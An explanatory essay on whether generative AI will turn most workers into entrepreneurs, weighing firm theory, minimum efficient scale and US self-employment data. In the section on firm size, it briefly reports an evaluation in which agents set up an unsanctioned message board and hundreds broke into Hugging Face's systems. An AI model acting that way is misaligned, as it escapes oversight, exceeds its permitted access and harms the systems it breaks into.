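# Whether AI will make everyone an entrepreneur

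## The claim, and what counts as an entrepreneur

Generative AI is software that produces text, program code, images and analysis on request. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, founders have been able to use it for work that once required hiring someone or paying an outside firm, such as writing a website, drafting a contract or answering customers. Newer systems, called agents, can complete many-step tasks with little supervision. Some technology executives, investors and economists conclude that many more people will work for themselves. The boldest version of the prediction is that most people will, whereas most workers in rich countries are now employees.

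### Who makes the claim

The best-known version of the claim comes from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. As Confino reported in *Could AI create a one-person unicorn?* (2024), Altman said that he and other technology executives had a betting pool on the year a one-person company would first be worth a billion dollars. Economists have since treated the remark as a question to test. *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship* (Gupta, Qian and colleagues, 2026) cites it at the start of a study of 94,789 US startups. But the remark has little bearing on ordinary workers, because one such company could exist while everyone else remained an employee.

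Even the record depends on how one counts. Dan Sutera, a startup founder whom Confino interviewed, would qualify the win of any founder who relied on contractors. In 2026 The New York Times presented Medvi, a telehealth company run by two brothers, as fulfilling Altman's prediction. Techdirt's *The New York Times Got Played By A Telehealth Scam* disputed almost all of that story and pointed to the apparently AI-generated doctors and patients in Medvi's advertisements.

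Altman's remarks about small businesses are more relevant here. On a podcast quoted in ITPro's *We are about to see the greatest boom*, he said that starting a small company had taken privilege, luck and resources, and that AI was about to cause a record boom in people starting them. In September 2026 he told Axios, in *Altman sees revenge of "idea guy"* (2026), that anyone who wants a company now has "genius-level employees in every area of expertise". His example was a man who used AI to write software for a niche in one industry and sold it to 50 customers at about $500 a month, or about $25,000 a month in total if they all paid that price. Axios cautioned that most people are doers rather than dreamers, and feel they lack the time or the AI skills to build a company on the side.

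Other proponents start from the job market. In *On the hiring line*, on Seth's Blog, the marketing writer Seth Godin observes that good jobs are getting harder to find while hiring an AI or a person for a task is easier than ever, and he advises people to do the hiring instead. Aravind Srinivas, who runs the AI search company Perplexity, has told workers who lose their jobs to AI that they can use the same tools to start a "mini business" (Rogelberg, *Perplexity CEO says AI layoffs aren't so bad*, 2026). *Welcome to GenE* (Bussgang, 2026), on Harvard's careers site, describes "the most entrepreneurial generation in history", which is going into business because entry-level jobs are scarce and tools are cheap. The idea also appears in academic writing, where Spohrer's *Is It Possible for Everyone to Be an Entrepreneur?* discusses low-cost digital workers as a proposed answer to automation.

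Several of these people have a financial interest in the claim. Altman and Srinivas sell AI, and Bussgang is a venture capitalist who illustrates his essay with a company his fund owns part of. This is a reason to check their evidence carefully, though it doesn't make them wrong.

*AI is becoming a first hire for small businesses* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that at least four million people in the United States used ChatGPT in March 2026 to plan, start, run or grow a business. About 29% of them were still planning, which leaves roughly 2.8 million with a business already running. Most were not in technology, and the largest groups worked in professional and agency services and in retail. The figure shows that owners find ChatGPT useful, but not how many of them would have stayed in a job without it. OpenAI itself expects modest businesses that launch faster or survive longer, and perhaps no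 wave of high-growth startups.

The fullest statement of the claim from an AI company is OpenAI's *The Participation Economy* (2026), a paper addressed to G20 ministers. OpenAI argues that in the industrial economy, institutions held the specialised labour, software development, market research and coordination that production requires. A person who wanted to use them had to join an organisation, hire one, or raise the money to build one. In OpenAI's account, AI agents offer the same capabilities separately and on demand, so a founder can test a market before hiring, earn revenue before seeking finance, or serve a market too small to interest a large firm. OpenAI concedes that established firms might still capture most of the gains, because they hold the data, distribution, capital and computing power.

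Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, makes the most careful version of the claim among economists. In her Senate testimony, *AI and the American Workforce* (2026), she suggested that AI may lower the minimum efficient scale of some knowledge work, which is the smallest size at which a business can produce about as cheaply as its rivals. In a Hoover Institution interview, *AI powered business formation* (2026), she gave the example of a consultant who used to need a junior colleague for the slides, a copy editor and someone to do the research. Software can now supply much of that help to a consultant working alone. Palagashvili calls her evidence descriptive rather than causal, and she expects a shift at the margin, with firms continuing to exist.

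### Three claims of different strength

These people are not all predicting the same thing. There are at least three claims in circulation:

- (a) More people start businesses.
- (b) More people make their main living from a business of their own.
- (c) Most people do.

It is easy to confuse these claims. The Economist's *How Artificial Intelligence could create first solo unicorn* reports the hope that AI will open business ownership to everybody, just as YouTube lets anybody start a channel. The comparison is apt but less encouraging than it sounds, because opening a channel is free, and making a living from one is harder. Altman's forecast of a boom in small businesses is claim (a). Godin is closer to (b), since he thinks people who do this well enough can do it for a living.

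Claim (c) has few defenders. Bussgang calls entrepreneurship "the default", but then says that not everyone should start a company. The economist Noah Smith comes closest to defending the claim. In *Will AI make companies outsource more, or less?* on his blog Noahpinion, he raises the possibility that "self-employment is the future of employment", with each person running a team of AI agents. But he also argues that AI could make strangers harder to trust, which would favour big companies, and he ends up expecting a vast number of solo owners alongside a few giant employers. An earlier Noahpinion post, *Salarymen, specialists, and small businesses*, divides future work among corporate generalists, specialists and small businesspeople, which fits claim (b) but not (c).

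Claim (c) is demanding because most workers can be owners only if businesses average fewer than one employee per owner. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *AI may be helping more people start their own businesses*, describes TurboAI, a study-aid company whose two founders employ 13 people and say they would have needed more than 100 a few years earlier. An economy made up entirely of companies like TurboAI would still have about six employees for every owner. The same article quotes Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, who welcomes the new companies because he expects them to grow and hire. If Slok is right, that hiring will benefit workers, but it will also raise the number of employees per owner and make claim (c) less likely to come true.

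### Who counts

A self-employed person works for profit or fees in her own business rather than for a wage. US surveys count the incorporated self-employed, who have set up a company and work for it, separately from the unincorporated. A solo business, which US statisticians call a nonemployer business, is run by its owner with no employees. An employer business has at least one paid employee. Smith says his blog is an incorporated business with no staff but him, so he is both self-employed and the owner of a solo business.

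These categories depend partly on how statisticians classify businesses. According to *The age of the solopreneur* (Tedeschi, Rama and Cruickshank, 2026), the US Census Bureau assumed until 2022 that any business above a certain revenue must have employees, and reclassified it even if the owner had declared none. When the Bureau raised its thresholds, the number of high-earning solo businesses jumped.

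"Entrepreneur" is an even looser term. Here it means someone who bears the risk of a business and decides what it sells. Some proponents use it much more broadly. Godin treats entrepreneurship as an emotional shift and plays down financial risk. Bussgang includes "joiners", employees of young companies who take on ambiguity and responsibility for results. Under that definition, most people could become entrepreneurs while remaining employees, and the prediction would lose most of its meaning. Venkatesh Rao, in *The Free-Agent Diverarchy* on his blog Contraptions, suspects that at least a third of self-supporting workers under 35 in rich countries are already free agents, but only under what he calls the loosest definition.

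Five cases show where the definitions part company.

| Case | Has she started a business? | Is it her main living? | Is she an entrepreneur in the narrower sense? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rideshare driver | Yes, a solo business | Yes, if she drives for most of her income | Mostly no |
| Laid-off programmer contracting for her old employer | Yes | Yes | Doubtful |
| Employee with an online shop on the side | Yes | No | Yes |
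| Owner of a registered company with no sales | On paper | No | Not yet |
| Owner of a shop run by AI agents | Yes | Yes, if she lives off the profit | Only while she decides what it sells |

The driver bears real risk because she supplies the car and fuel, but the platform designs the service and typically sets the fare. Rao objects to people confusing free agency with this kind of work "under the API", in which software assigns the tasks and the worker is less free than an employee. The driver may also be missing from the business statistics. The usual early sign of a new US business is a business application, a request to the tax authority for an Employer Identification Number, and many people with gig income never file one. Palagashvili and her interviewer Steven Davis explain that an owner needs the number to hire staff and, in practice, to insure the business or borrow in its name.

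A programmer who becomes self-employed may keep doing the same work at the same desk, for a client who decides what she builds. She takes on more risk without gaining much more control. She still counts as self-employed, and Palagashvili told the Senate that federal household surveys cannot distinguish a worker who saw an opportunity from one whose employer stopped hiring. Total employment also stays the same, although the programmer has lost her employer's benefits.

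The online shop's owner chooses the goods and loses money if they don't sell, so she is more of an entrepreneur than the programmer. But a survey that sorts people by their main job will record her as an employee. Growth in side businesses could therefore make claim (a) true without affecting claim (b).

Counts of company filings can overstate the number of working businesses. Marginal Revolution's *More firms more dynamism* (2026) cites record numbers of new companies, but its figures count incorporation papers, which would include a company that never finds a customer. The Next Web's *Altman sells startup optimism days after warning of 'sobering' AI* makes the same point about business applications, which are cheap to file, and adds that starting a business is not the same as running one.

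The shop run by agents is the hardest case, and no longer purely hypothetical. In 2025, according to The Economist, the AI company Anthropic let its Claude model run a vending machine at its headquarters. The model found suppliers and took requests, but it gave too many discounts and failed to make money. Today's models are much stronger. OpenAI describes the human role as setting the goals, judging the results and answering for them. An owner who does this still fits the narrower definition. If the agents pick the stock and set the prices, she is closer to a shareholder, and her income is a return on what she put in rather than pay for work.

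### The argument in five premises

Put in order, the case for a world of entrepreneurs goes like this:

1. AI does cheaply the tasks that a new business must otherwise staff or buy.
2. The cost of those tasks is what stops people from starting.
3. So more people start.
4. Enough of the new businesses last, and pay better than a job.
5. This stays true as AI improves and everyone has it.

Claim (a) needs only the first three premises, and the third follows from the first two. Premise 1 looks safer than premise 2. The Economist reports a trial in which 776 professionals at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble worked on a real business problem, alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Individuals with AI did as well as pairs without it. However, they all worked for an established company, and none had to find a first customer.

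Premise 2 is weaker. Among the active business owners in OpenAI's analysis, 12% were in home and trade services and 8% in food and hospitality. A new restaurant needs a kitchen, a lease and cooks, and cheaper menu copy does little to provide them. Claim (a) can still hold, because it requires only that the cost of office work was holding back some people. Claim (c) requires that cost to be the main obstacle for a large part of the workforce, including the many who, if Axios is right, don't feel able to run a company.

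Claim (b) also needs premise 4. In (b), "better than a job" means better than the job a person can actually get. If AI makes good jobs scarce, more people will find that a business pays better than the jobs open to them, even if businesses earn no more than they do now. Srinivas and Bussgang both rely on this argument. Claim (b) would then be true, but many of the new owners would be worse off than they were as employees.

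Premise 5 is necessary for a lasting rise in self-employment, though not for a rise over the next year or two. It is also necessary for claim (c), since moving most of the workforce out of wage jobs would presumably take many years of improving AI. The premise could fail in two ways. First, competitors could copy the business. Annabelle Gawer of the University of Surrey told The Economist that the technology that makes a business easy to start also makes its idea easy to copy. Second, AI could take over the founder's work too. Windows Central's *Sam Altman lays out bold vision for AGI* reports that Altman and his friends have moved on from betting on the one-person company and are now guessing when AI agents will run a billion-dollar company with no people.

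## Why cheaper tasks could mean more and smaller firms

The first two premises, that AI makes a new business's tasks cheap and that the cost of those tasks is what stops people from starting one, raise the older question of why most people work for firms. If firms exist mainly because tasks are expensive to buy one at a time, cheap AI should let more people leave them. If firms exist because some people are much better than others at running a business, cheap AI could lead fewer people to leave.

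### Why firms exist

Ronald Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, asked why an economy that runs on prices contains any firms. In principle, everyone could be a contractor, and a publisher could buy each hour of editing on the open market. Coase answered that using the market has costs. The buyer has to find out the going price and negotiate a contract, then do both again for the next job. Economists now call these transaction costs, the costs of finding, agreeing with, paying and checking on someone outside the firm. An employer replaces many such contracts with one, in which the employee accepts a wage and agrees to follow directions within limits. The employer fills in the details later, which is useful when nobody can say in advance what the work will be.

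In Coase's account, one giant firm doesn't do everything because each extra activity becomes harder to organise as a firm grows, and the person in charge makes more mistakes about where to put people and money. A firm therefore expands until organising one more transaction internally costs as much as carrying it out on the market.

AI could move that boundary by making the market cheaper to use. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect AI agents to lower the costs of searching, communicating and contracting, which would help a solo owner buy work she can't do herself. They also expect new frictions, such as congestion. If sending a proposal costs nothing, buyers may receive thousands.

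Much of what AI does for a small business is simpler than this, though. A consultant whose software drafts her slides no longer needs a contractor to do it. She treats the software more as she would an employee, giving it general instructions and correcting it as she goes. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) compares specifying an AI system's goal to writing a contract, since neither can cover every case, and warns that the designer can't be sure what goal the system is actually pursuing. An owner who has ten agents and no employees therefore still has to check the agents' work.

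"Smaller" can also mean two different things here. Coase measured a firm by how many transactions it organises, while the prediction about entrepreneurs is about the number of employees per owner. The consultant who stops using a design agency has enlarged her firm in Coase's sense without hiring anyone. TurboAI, too, has a much smaller staff than its output would suggest. AI could easily produce firms that do more with fewer employees.

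### How small a business can be

Minimum efficient scale is a better guide to headcount. It exists because some costs don't shrink with the business. Palagashvili's consultant, for example, wouldn't have had enough work for a researcher, an editor and a slide designer while working alone.

Fixed costs are a handicap for small firms, which spread them over fewer projects. Suppose a support team costs $300,000 a year however many projects a firm takes on. A firm with ten projects pays $30,000 of support for each, while a consultant with two pays $150,000 for each and can't match the larger firm's prices. If software does the same work for $15,000 a year, the larger firm pays $1,500 a project and the consultant pays $7,500. The gap shrinks from $120,000 a project to $6,000, which she can make up by doing slightly better work or by having no office.

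*Prompted to Start* (Bena, Bian and Giannetti, 2026) similarly describes how generative AI can cut the fixed costs of starting a firm by taking over tasks outside the core product, such as prototyping, marketing and customer support. Output can then grow without a proportional rise in staff.

The software also lets an owner avoid making a first hire. In the Hoover Institution interview, Steven Davis pointed out that taking on even one employee brings paperwork and overhead, but he asked why the same logic wouldn't favour businesses with a few employees, or more contracting with freelancers. Palagashvili agreed that small employers were equally plausible and said she hadn't tested for them. So the theory predicts smaller firms, only some of which need be one-person firms. This fits the startups that Bena and colleagues studied. Those founded in exposed industries after generative AI spread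 had about 25% fewer employees, but were still far from being one-person firms. The sample comes from Crunchbase, a database of innovative companies, so it leaves out most ordinary one-person businesses.

Citadel Securities uses "minimum efficient scale" more loosely, to mean the revenue at which hiring a specialist becomes worthwhile, according to *Business Applications Jump 24% as AI Lowers Startup Costs* in the trade publication PYMNTS. An owner can use that threshold to decide when to hire, but not to judge whether a small firm can compete.

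AI lowers minimum efficient scale only where it reduces the fixed cost that was keeping small firms out. For a restaurant, that cost is the kitchen. For a company building its own frontier AI system, it is data, computing power and specialised staff, which Bena and colleagues expect to favour established firms.

### Large firms get the same tools

Anything that helps a consultant work alone may also help a manager run a company of ten thousand people. Coase saw the same problem with the telephone. He wrote that the telephone and telegraph would tend to make firms larger, because they let managers organise people at a distance. But he added in a footnote that most inventions lower both the cost of organising and the cost of using the market, and that firms would shrink if the telephone lowered the cost of using the market more.

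Later models distinguish between kinds of technology. The economist Luis Garicano (2023) summarises the predictions of his work with Esteban Rossi-Hansberg, in which workers handle ordinary problems and pass hard ones up to managers. Easier communication lets each manager help more workers, so organisations grow. Hierarchies become shorter when information technology lets workers find answers themselves. Generative AI plausibly has both effects, because it can answer a junior analyst's question and also summarise forty analysts' reports for their boss.

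How far this could enlarge a firm depends on what managers must still do themselves. In the model in *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (2026), each subordinate takes some of a manager's time, partly for routine work and partly for decisions that need a human. AI reduces only the routine part. Suppose, for illustration, that each subordinate takes 10% of a manager's time today, and a fifth of that goes to decisions that need a human. The manager can now supervise 10 people. If AI eliminated the routine part, each subordinate would take 2% of her time and she could supervise 50. If no decision needed a human, there would be no upper limit on how many people she could supervise.

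The most detailed treatment comes from two economists and an AI researcher at Google DeepMind. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, distinguish competence, which is how good an agent is at a task, from coordination, which is how well agents work together. Their agents may be people or copies of an AI model. In their worked example, output per member rises at first as a firm divides up the work, then falls as members spend more effort keeping in step. The size at which it peaks is

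best size = 1.75 ÷ (1 − c) − 1

where c is the members' average coordination ability. Competence does not appear in the formula. A more competent firm produces more at every size, but its best size stays where it was. Coordination matters enormously. Most people in the example, its coders and writers, score 0.75, which gives a best size of 6. A score of 0.9 gives about 16, and 0.99 gives 174. Above 1 there is no best size, because every extra member makes the others more productive, and in a large enough market one giant AI firm takes over.

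Cheaper tasks therefore help small firms as long as AI improves mainly in competence, which Imas and colleagues think is the case now. In their model, firms might shrink at first, as managers do more with agents, and then grow suddenly if AI passes the coordination threshold. As evidence that it hasn't yet, they cite the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, who in September 2026 attributed less than 10% of recent frontier breakthroughs to agents working together. They also cite a July 2026 evaluation in which roughly 1,200 agents set up an unsanctioned message board and about 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They count this as a failure of coordination because the agents weren't doing their assigned task, but it could equally be evidence that agents can organise themselves.

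In the model, niche markets can support small human firms even when the main market has a giant firm, because a giant needs enormous demand to benefit from its size. This fits OpenAI's hope that founders will serve markets too small to interest a large company. These outcomes are scenarios that follow from the model's assumptions, not forecasts. The model also doesn't address who becomes an owner. Its firms break even and people earn wages, so a founder makes no profit from a small firm.

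*The Headless Firm* (2026) suggests that the effect on firm size will differ by industry. Cheaper coordination favours large firms where the relevant knowledge is stable, as in logistics and manufacturing. Where knowledge changes quickly, smaller firms have the advantage, because large firms have to keep rewriting their internal systems at a cost that grows faster than the firm. If this is right, software and marketing should fragment while warehousing consolidates, and overall self-employment could rise or fall.

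### When the best managers take over

Unlike the explanations so far, *On the Size Distribution of Business Firms* (Lucas, 1978) gives the most weight to who runs each firm. In its theory, people differ in managerial talent, and the market sorts them into managers and employees. A firm is one manager with the workers and capital she controls. As Garicano explains, abler managers get more out of the same workers, so they run larger firms, and their earnings rise faster than their talent. People below a certain level of talent do better working for one of these managers.

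A simpler version without capital shows what better management tools could do. A manager of talent z with n employees produces z × n^γ, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well she can manage a larger staff. She hires until one more worker adds only as much as he costs. At that point, wages equal a share γ of her output, and she keeps the rest. Owning the firm beats taking a job only if she keeps more than one wage, which requires more than γ ÷ (1 − γ) employees.

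With γ at 0.8, the smallest firm worth running has 4 employees. If AI makes large teams easier to manage and γ rises to 0.9, the minimum becomes 9. The owners of the smallest firms would then earn more working for a more able owner, and the economy would have fewer, larger firms. Most people could be owners only if γ were below one half, because otherwise even the smallest firm has at least one employee per owner. Lucas tested his theory on US data and found that firm size rose with national income, as he expected.

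But this version leaves out the solo businesses that optimists have in mind, because a manager with no employees produces nothing in it. Able managers in the model also crowd out weaker ones by competing for scarce workers, which pushes up wages until small owners give up and take jobs. AI agents aren't scarce in that way because, as Imas and colleagues stress, a firm can copy them for the cost of the computing power. If agents do the work of employees, a brilliant consultant doesn't need to hire mediocre consultants away from their own practices. She can still take their clients by charging less, so the competition moves from wages to prices.

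The effect also depends on whether AI can only advise or can also do the work. Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, model people who either work alone or join firms in which the more knowledgeable help the less knowledgeable with hard problems. AI that can only advise benefits the least knowledgeable most, because it answers their questions without competing for their work. This would plausibly weaken one reason for a beginner to work under an expert. AI that can also do the work mainly benefits the most knowledgeable, who can direct many agents at low cost. Current agents are moving towards the second kind, which increases total output but favours people who were already well placed to run a business.

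### What happens to the tasks of running a business

Economists usually analyse automation by breaking work into tasks. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo set out the standard version in *Automation and New Tasks* (2019). When machines take over a task, they displace the people who did it. Production also becomes cheaper, so firms sell more and need more of the tasks that people still do. New tasks then appear in which people have an advantage. Whether workers gain overall depends on which of these effects are larger. Machines only slightly cheaper than the workers they replace can displace many people while barely lowering prices.

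A caterer who opens her own business has to find clients, set prices, cook, and answer for anything that goes wrong. She also has to keep accounts, build a website, write menus, draft contracts and answer enquiries. AI now does much of this second group of tasks, and it may later make some of her decisions about pricing and clients too. This gives her time to cater another wedding if she used to do the paperwork herself, or saves her money if she used to pay someone else, who then loses a customer.

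The people paid to do these tasks, such as bookkeepers, copywriters and web designers, are often self-employed, and small businesses are natural clients for them. The same fall in prices that lets a caterer open could put a copywriter out of business. Proponents tend to count the businesses that open and leave out those that close, although both change the number of people in business for themselves.

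New tasks could make up some of the loss. Somebody has to choose the agents, set them up and check what they produce, and a solo business could sell this as a service. Figures that Palagashvili gave the Senate suggest that AI has so far replaced and created tasks at roughly equal rates. Among firms using AI, 10% had it replace workers' tasks and 11% had it create new ones, while 44% used it to help workers with existing tasks. But these firms have staff, so the figures don't show whether the new tasks will become separate businesses.

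The effect also depends on which tasks are automated. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) compares accounting clerks with inventory clerks, two occupations in which computers took over routine work, with opposite effects on jobs and pay. When automation removes the simple tasks, the remaining work demands more expertise, so fewer people qualify and they earn more. When it removes the expert tasks, more people can do the job and it pays less. AI that does a business owner's filing is like the first case, while AI that supplies the legal and technical knowledge so that anyone can run the business is like the second. The second would add more owners but make it harder for them to live on what they earn.

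### One person's decision

All of this comes together when someone with a job decides whether to leave it. On purely financial grounds, she should start the business if

revenue − costs > wage + benefits + risk premium

The right-hand side is her threshold. Benefits can be a large part of it in the United States. Davis and Palagashvili explain in the Hoover Institution interview that it is hard to get the tax advantages of health cover there without being an employee, and that freelancers complain of very high prices. The risk premium is the extra income she would want to accept not knowing what she will earn.

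In this invented example, a designer earns $120,000 a year plus benefits worth $25,000. She wants another $15,000 for the risk, so her threshold for working on her own is $160,000. She could bring in $220,000 on her own.

| | Before AI | With AI, same prices | With AI, prices a quarter lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 220 | 220 | 165 |
| Support costs | 90 | 15 | 15 |
| Profit | 130 | 205 | 150 |
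| Threshold | 160 | 160 | 160 |
| Decision | Keeps her job | Leaves | Keeps her job |

AI saves her 75, which is more than enough to change her mind. But her rivals have the same software. Once they cut prices by a quarter, her profit falls to 150 and she is better off staying. Any price cut of more than about 20% would make staying the better choice.

The result is sensitive to the details. If lower prices and faster work brought her just over 6% more business at no extra cost, she would clear the threshold again. She would also leave if her wage fell below 110, but she would be worse off than she is now. Her employer has AI too, and if it made her more valuable there and she got a raise of 45, she would stay even at the old prices.

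Even after the price cut, profit is 150 in the last column, against 130 in the first. Anyone with the same prospects and a threshold between those two figures, perhaps because a spouse's job provides the family's health insurance, now starts a business and would not have done so before. So cheaper tasks can produce more owners even after competition has taken most of the saving. The number of new owners depends on how many people have thresholds in that range, and most workers would become owners only if an extraordinary number did.

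### What stops people from starting

According to Axios' *Go start a business* (2026), a founder used to need a lawyer, an accountant, a developer, a designer, a copywriter and a researcher, and the expense kept many ideas from becoming businesses. The article claims that a lack of capital or a team no longer stops people from starting a business, and that the only remaining barrier is the founder.

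Lack of capital may never have been what stopped most people from starting a business. In *Liquidity Constraints, Household Wealth, and Entrepreneurship* (2004), Erik Hurst and Annamaria Lusardi found that a US household's chance of starting a business was essentially unrelated to its wealth for most of the population, and rose with wealth only among the richest 5%. If lack of money were holding people back, the chance should rise with wealth more generally. Wealth also mattered no more for businesses with high starting costs than for those with low ones. People who received an inheritance were more likely to start a business, but so were people who would only receive one later, which suggests that the link partly reflects the kind of family they came from. Households in places where house prices had soared had more to borrow against, but they started no more businesses than others.

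This counts against the idea that most would-be founders were too poor to start a business, which is part of Altman's case. It weakens Palagashvili's case less, because someone with ample savings can still stay in her job if a business with 90 in support costs would earn too little. Lowering those costs changes her decision even if she never needed a loan.

*On the Nature of Entrepreneurship*, a more recent study from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, uses US tax and social security records for a large population of business owners. It also finds little sign that a shortage of funds keeps people out of business ownership, and little sign that high risk does. If so, the designer's risk premium of 15 may be too high for many people, and the threshold is mostly wage and benefits.

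In *What Do Small Businesses Do?* (2011), Hurst and Benjamin Pugsley used surveys of founders who were just starting out. Most planned to sell an existing service to existing customers rather than bring a new idea to market, and had little desire to grow or innovate. They were typically tradespeople, lawyers, estate agents, health-care providers, shopkeepers and restaurant owners. Many gave reasons other than money for starting a business, such as being their own boss or choosing their hours.

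Owners who don't want to grow partly support the prediction, since a business that stays small adds few employees per owner. But if new owners mostly offer what others already sell, to the same customers, entry on a large scale should produce the same price cuts that kept the designer in her job. An owner who values independence may accept those cuts, so her threshold would be lower than the table assumes and she might stay in business on 140. Coase mentions shopkeepers who were said to earn less than their own assistants.

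The Minneapolis study found a smaller role for such motives, likely in part because it focuses on the typical dollar of self-employment income, while earlier surveys focused on the typical self-employed person. Its approach gives high earners more weight. Hurst and Pugsley's finding seems more relevant here, because the typical person is a better guide to how many people will become owners.

The Economist's *America has become an entrepreneur’s paradise* reports that for at least two decades around 60% of Americans have told Gallup they would rather start their own business than work for someone else. Yet fewer than 10% were self-employed in 2020. Part of that gap surely reflects the difference between liking an idea and acting on it. AI can narrow the rest for consultants and designers, because office work was a large share of the cost of working for themselves. Cheaper software helps plumbers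 and hairdressers much less, because they spend comparatively little on such work.

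## What computers, the internet, cloud services and platforms did to self-employment

Computers, networks, rented servers and apps such as Uber each made some part of running a business much cheaper, mostly as predicted. People also predicted that each would lead to smaller firms or more self-employment, but self-employment rose much less than they expected, for different reasons each time.

### Computers and networks

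In *Electronic Markets and Electronic Hierarchies* (1986), Malone, Yates and Benjamin, like Coase, compared doing a job inside a firm with buying it on the market. An outside supplier can usually produce more cheaply because it serves many buyers, but using one takes more coordination. Computers make coordination cheaper in both cases, but Malone and colleagues predicted that buying would benefit more because it requires more coordination.

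Suppose a company can make a part for $100 plus $10 in coordination costs, or buy it from an outside supplier for $90 plus $25 in coordination costs. Making the part is cheaper, at $110 rather than $115. If computers halve both coordination costs, buying it becomes cheaper, at $102.50 rather than $105.

Their main example was airline booking. The market grew as predicted: after computerised reservation systems arrived, the share of bookings that went through travel agents rose from 35% to 70%. But two airlines, United and American, owned the systems. United's initially sold only United flights, and American's listed American flights first. Rivals and regulators eventually forced both to drop the bias, after which United and American earned a significant fee from the other airlines.

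The first statistical evidence also supported the prediction. Brynjolfsson, Malone and colleagues (1994), in *Does Information Technology Lead to Smaller Firms?*, compared US industries' investment in information technology with four measures of firm size, including employees and sales per firm. Average firm size later fell in industries that invested more, with the strongest effect two to three years after the investment.

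However, smaller firms don't necessarily mean more owners. A factory that starts hiring its machine operators through a staffing agency has shrunk, but the operators are still employees. *The Changing Nature of Work*, the introduction to a volume from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports an estimate by Matthew Dey and Susan Houseman that contract workers rose from 1.7% of manufacturing's core workforce in 1990 to 10% in 2015. Work moved from firms to the market, as Malone and colleagues expected, but the sellers were other firms.

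Later evidence, by contrast, links information technology to larger firms, at least by sales. In *Information Technology, Firm Size, and Industrial Concentration* (2023), Brynjolfsson, Jin and colleagues followed about 5,000 US firms using confidential Census data. Firms that invested more in information technology sold more, and sales became concentrated in fewer firms. The effect on the number of employees was smaller and less clear. In an article about an early version of the work, Brynjolfsson, Jin and Wang give the example of CVS, which used software to copy a process across 4,000 pharmacies. A family pharmacy could also buy a computer, but could use it in only one shop.

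The two Brynjolfsson studies may be compatible, because they cover different periods and the effect may depend on the industry. Slides for the later version, by Brynjolfsson, Jin and colleagues (2025), show that average firm size fell in manufacturing but rose in retail, wholesale and services. Computers plausibly made it easier for manufacturers to buy parts and labour from others, and for retailers to run hundreds of identical shops. The second effect matters more for self-employment, because small owners have traditionally made their living in shops and services.

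### Fewer new firms and fewer self-employed

The rate at which new firms were started in the US fell for decades as computers spread, though it should have risen if computers had made it much easier to go into business. *The Role of Entrepreneurship in US Job Creation and Economic Dynamism* (Decker, Haltiwanger and colleagues, 2014) reports the start-up rate, which is new firms as a share of all firms, counting only those with at least one employee. It averaged 12.0% in the late 1980s and 10.6% just before the recession of 2007–09, then dropped below 8%. New firms weren't any larger to make up for the decline. The share of workers employed by firms up to five years old fell from 18.9% in the late 1980s to 13.4% before the recession.

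The fall is smaller in absolute numbers. According to the Richmond Fed, part of the US central bank, Americans started 564,000 firms in 1977 and 557,000 in 2006. But the first figure was 16.5% of all firms and the second only 10.8%, because the economy had grown. The number of people who could have started a firm had also risen. The internet didn't reverse this decline. If these figures are comparable with Decker's, it can't have caused most of the decline before the recession either, because most of that came before 1990.

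It isn't clear how much computers contributed to the decline. Decker and colleagues suggest that information technology may have helped large firms coordinate work across many locations. This fits retail, where single-shop firms' share of activity fell from 60% in 1967 to 39% in 1997 as chains spread. But the start-up rate fell in every major sector, and the share of workers in young firms fell in all 50 states. Regulation and the rising cost of training staff are other possible causes, and Decker and colleagues say they have no explanation. In high-tech industries, the start-up rate began to fall only after 2000, later than in other industries. Computers may well have encouraged people to start computer companies but not other kinds of business.

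These figures leave out solo businesses, which could have multiplied unnoticed. Household surveys do cover their owners, and they also show a fall in the self-employed share of workers. Hipple and Hammond, economists at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, report that the unincorporated self-employed fell from 8.7% of US workers in 1994 to 6.4% in 2015, while the incorporated self-employed rose from 3.5% to 3.7%. Hipple and Hammond attribute part of the unincorporated decline to the shrinking number of farmers and part to owners' growing tendency to incorporate. But incorporation can't explain much of the decline, because the incorporated share rose by only 0.2 points while the unincorporated share fell by 2.3.

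Pew Research Center's *National Trends in Self-Employment and Job Creation* puts total self-employment at 10.2% of workers in 1976, 12.2% at a peak in 1994, and 10% in 2014. Measuring from the 1994 peak exaggerates the fall. In 2014, after nearly four decades of computing, the rate was about where it started.

Owners did become more likely to work alone. Hipple and Hammond report that 18.7% of the unincorporated self-employed had paid employees in 2000, and 14.3% in 2015. Combining this with their overall rates shows what changed:

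| Share of all US workers | 2000 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Unincorporated, with employees | 1.4% | 0.9% |
| Unincorporated, without employees | 6.1% | 5.5% |

Owners with employees declined by about a third, and owners without employees by about a tenth. So the typical owner's business got smaller, as the theory of minimum efficient scale would suggest, but this was because employers declined faster than solo owners. A rising share of one-person businesses is therefore weak evidence that more people are going into business.

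In 2015, unincorporated self-employment was most common in construction and extraction occupations, at 14.8%, and least common in office and administrative support, at 1.4%. Computers had changed office work far more than construction work, but most of the office workers whose jobs they changed remained employees.

### Cloud services

The cloud is a better test of whether lower costs bring in new founders, because it arrived suddenly and affected some industries much more than others. Before 2006, anyone starting a web company had to buy servers, networking equipment and database software before knowing whether they would have any customers. That year Amazon began renting out computing power and storage through Amazon Web Services. Founders could start by renting a tiny amount of both and rent more as the company grew.

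In *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital* (2018), Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf studied how the cloud affected start-ups funded by venture capitalists, who buy shares in risky young companies. Their data covered 8,961 US start-ups that raised a first round between 2002 and 2010. They used difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in an affected group with the change in a less affected group. They identified the affected industries by looking for words such as "online" and "hosting" in company descriptions. These industries included software, online retail and media, but not drug development, semiconductors or energy.

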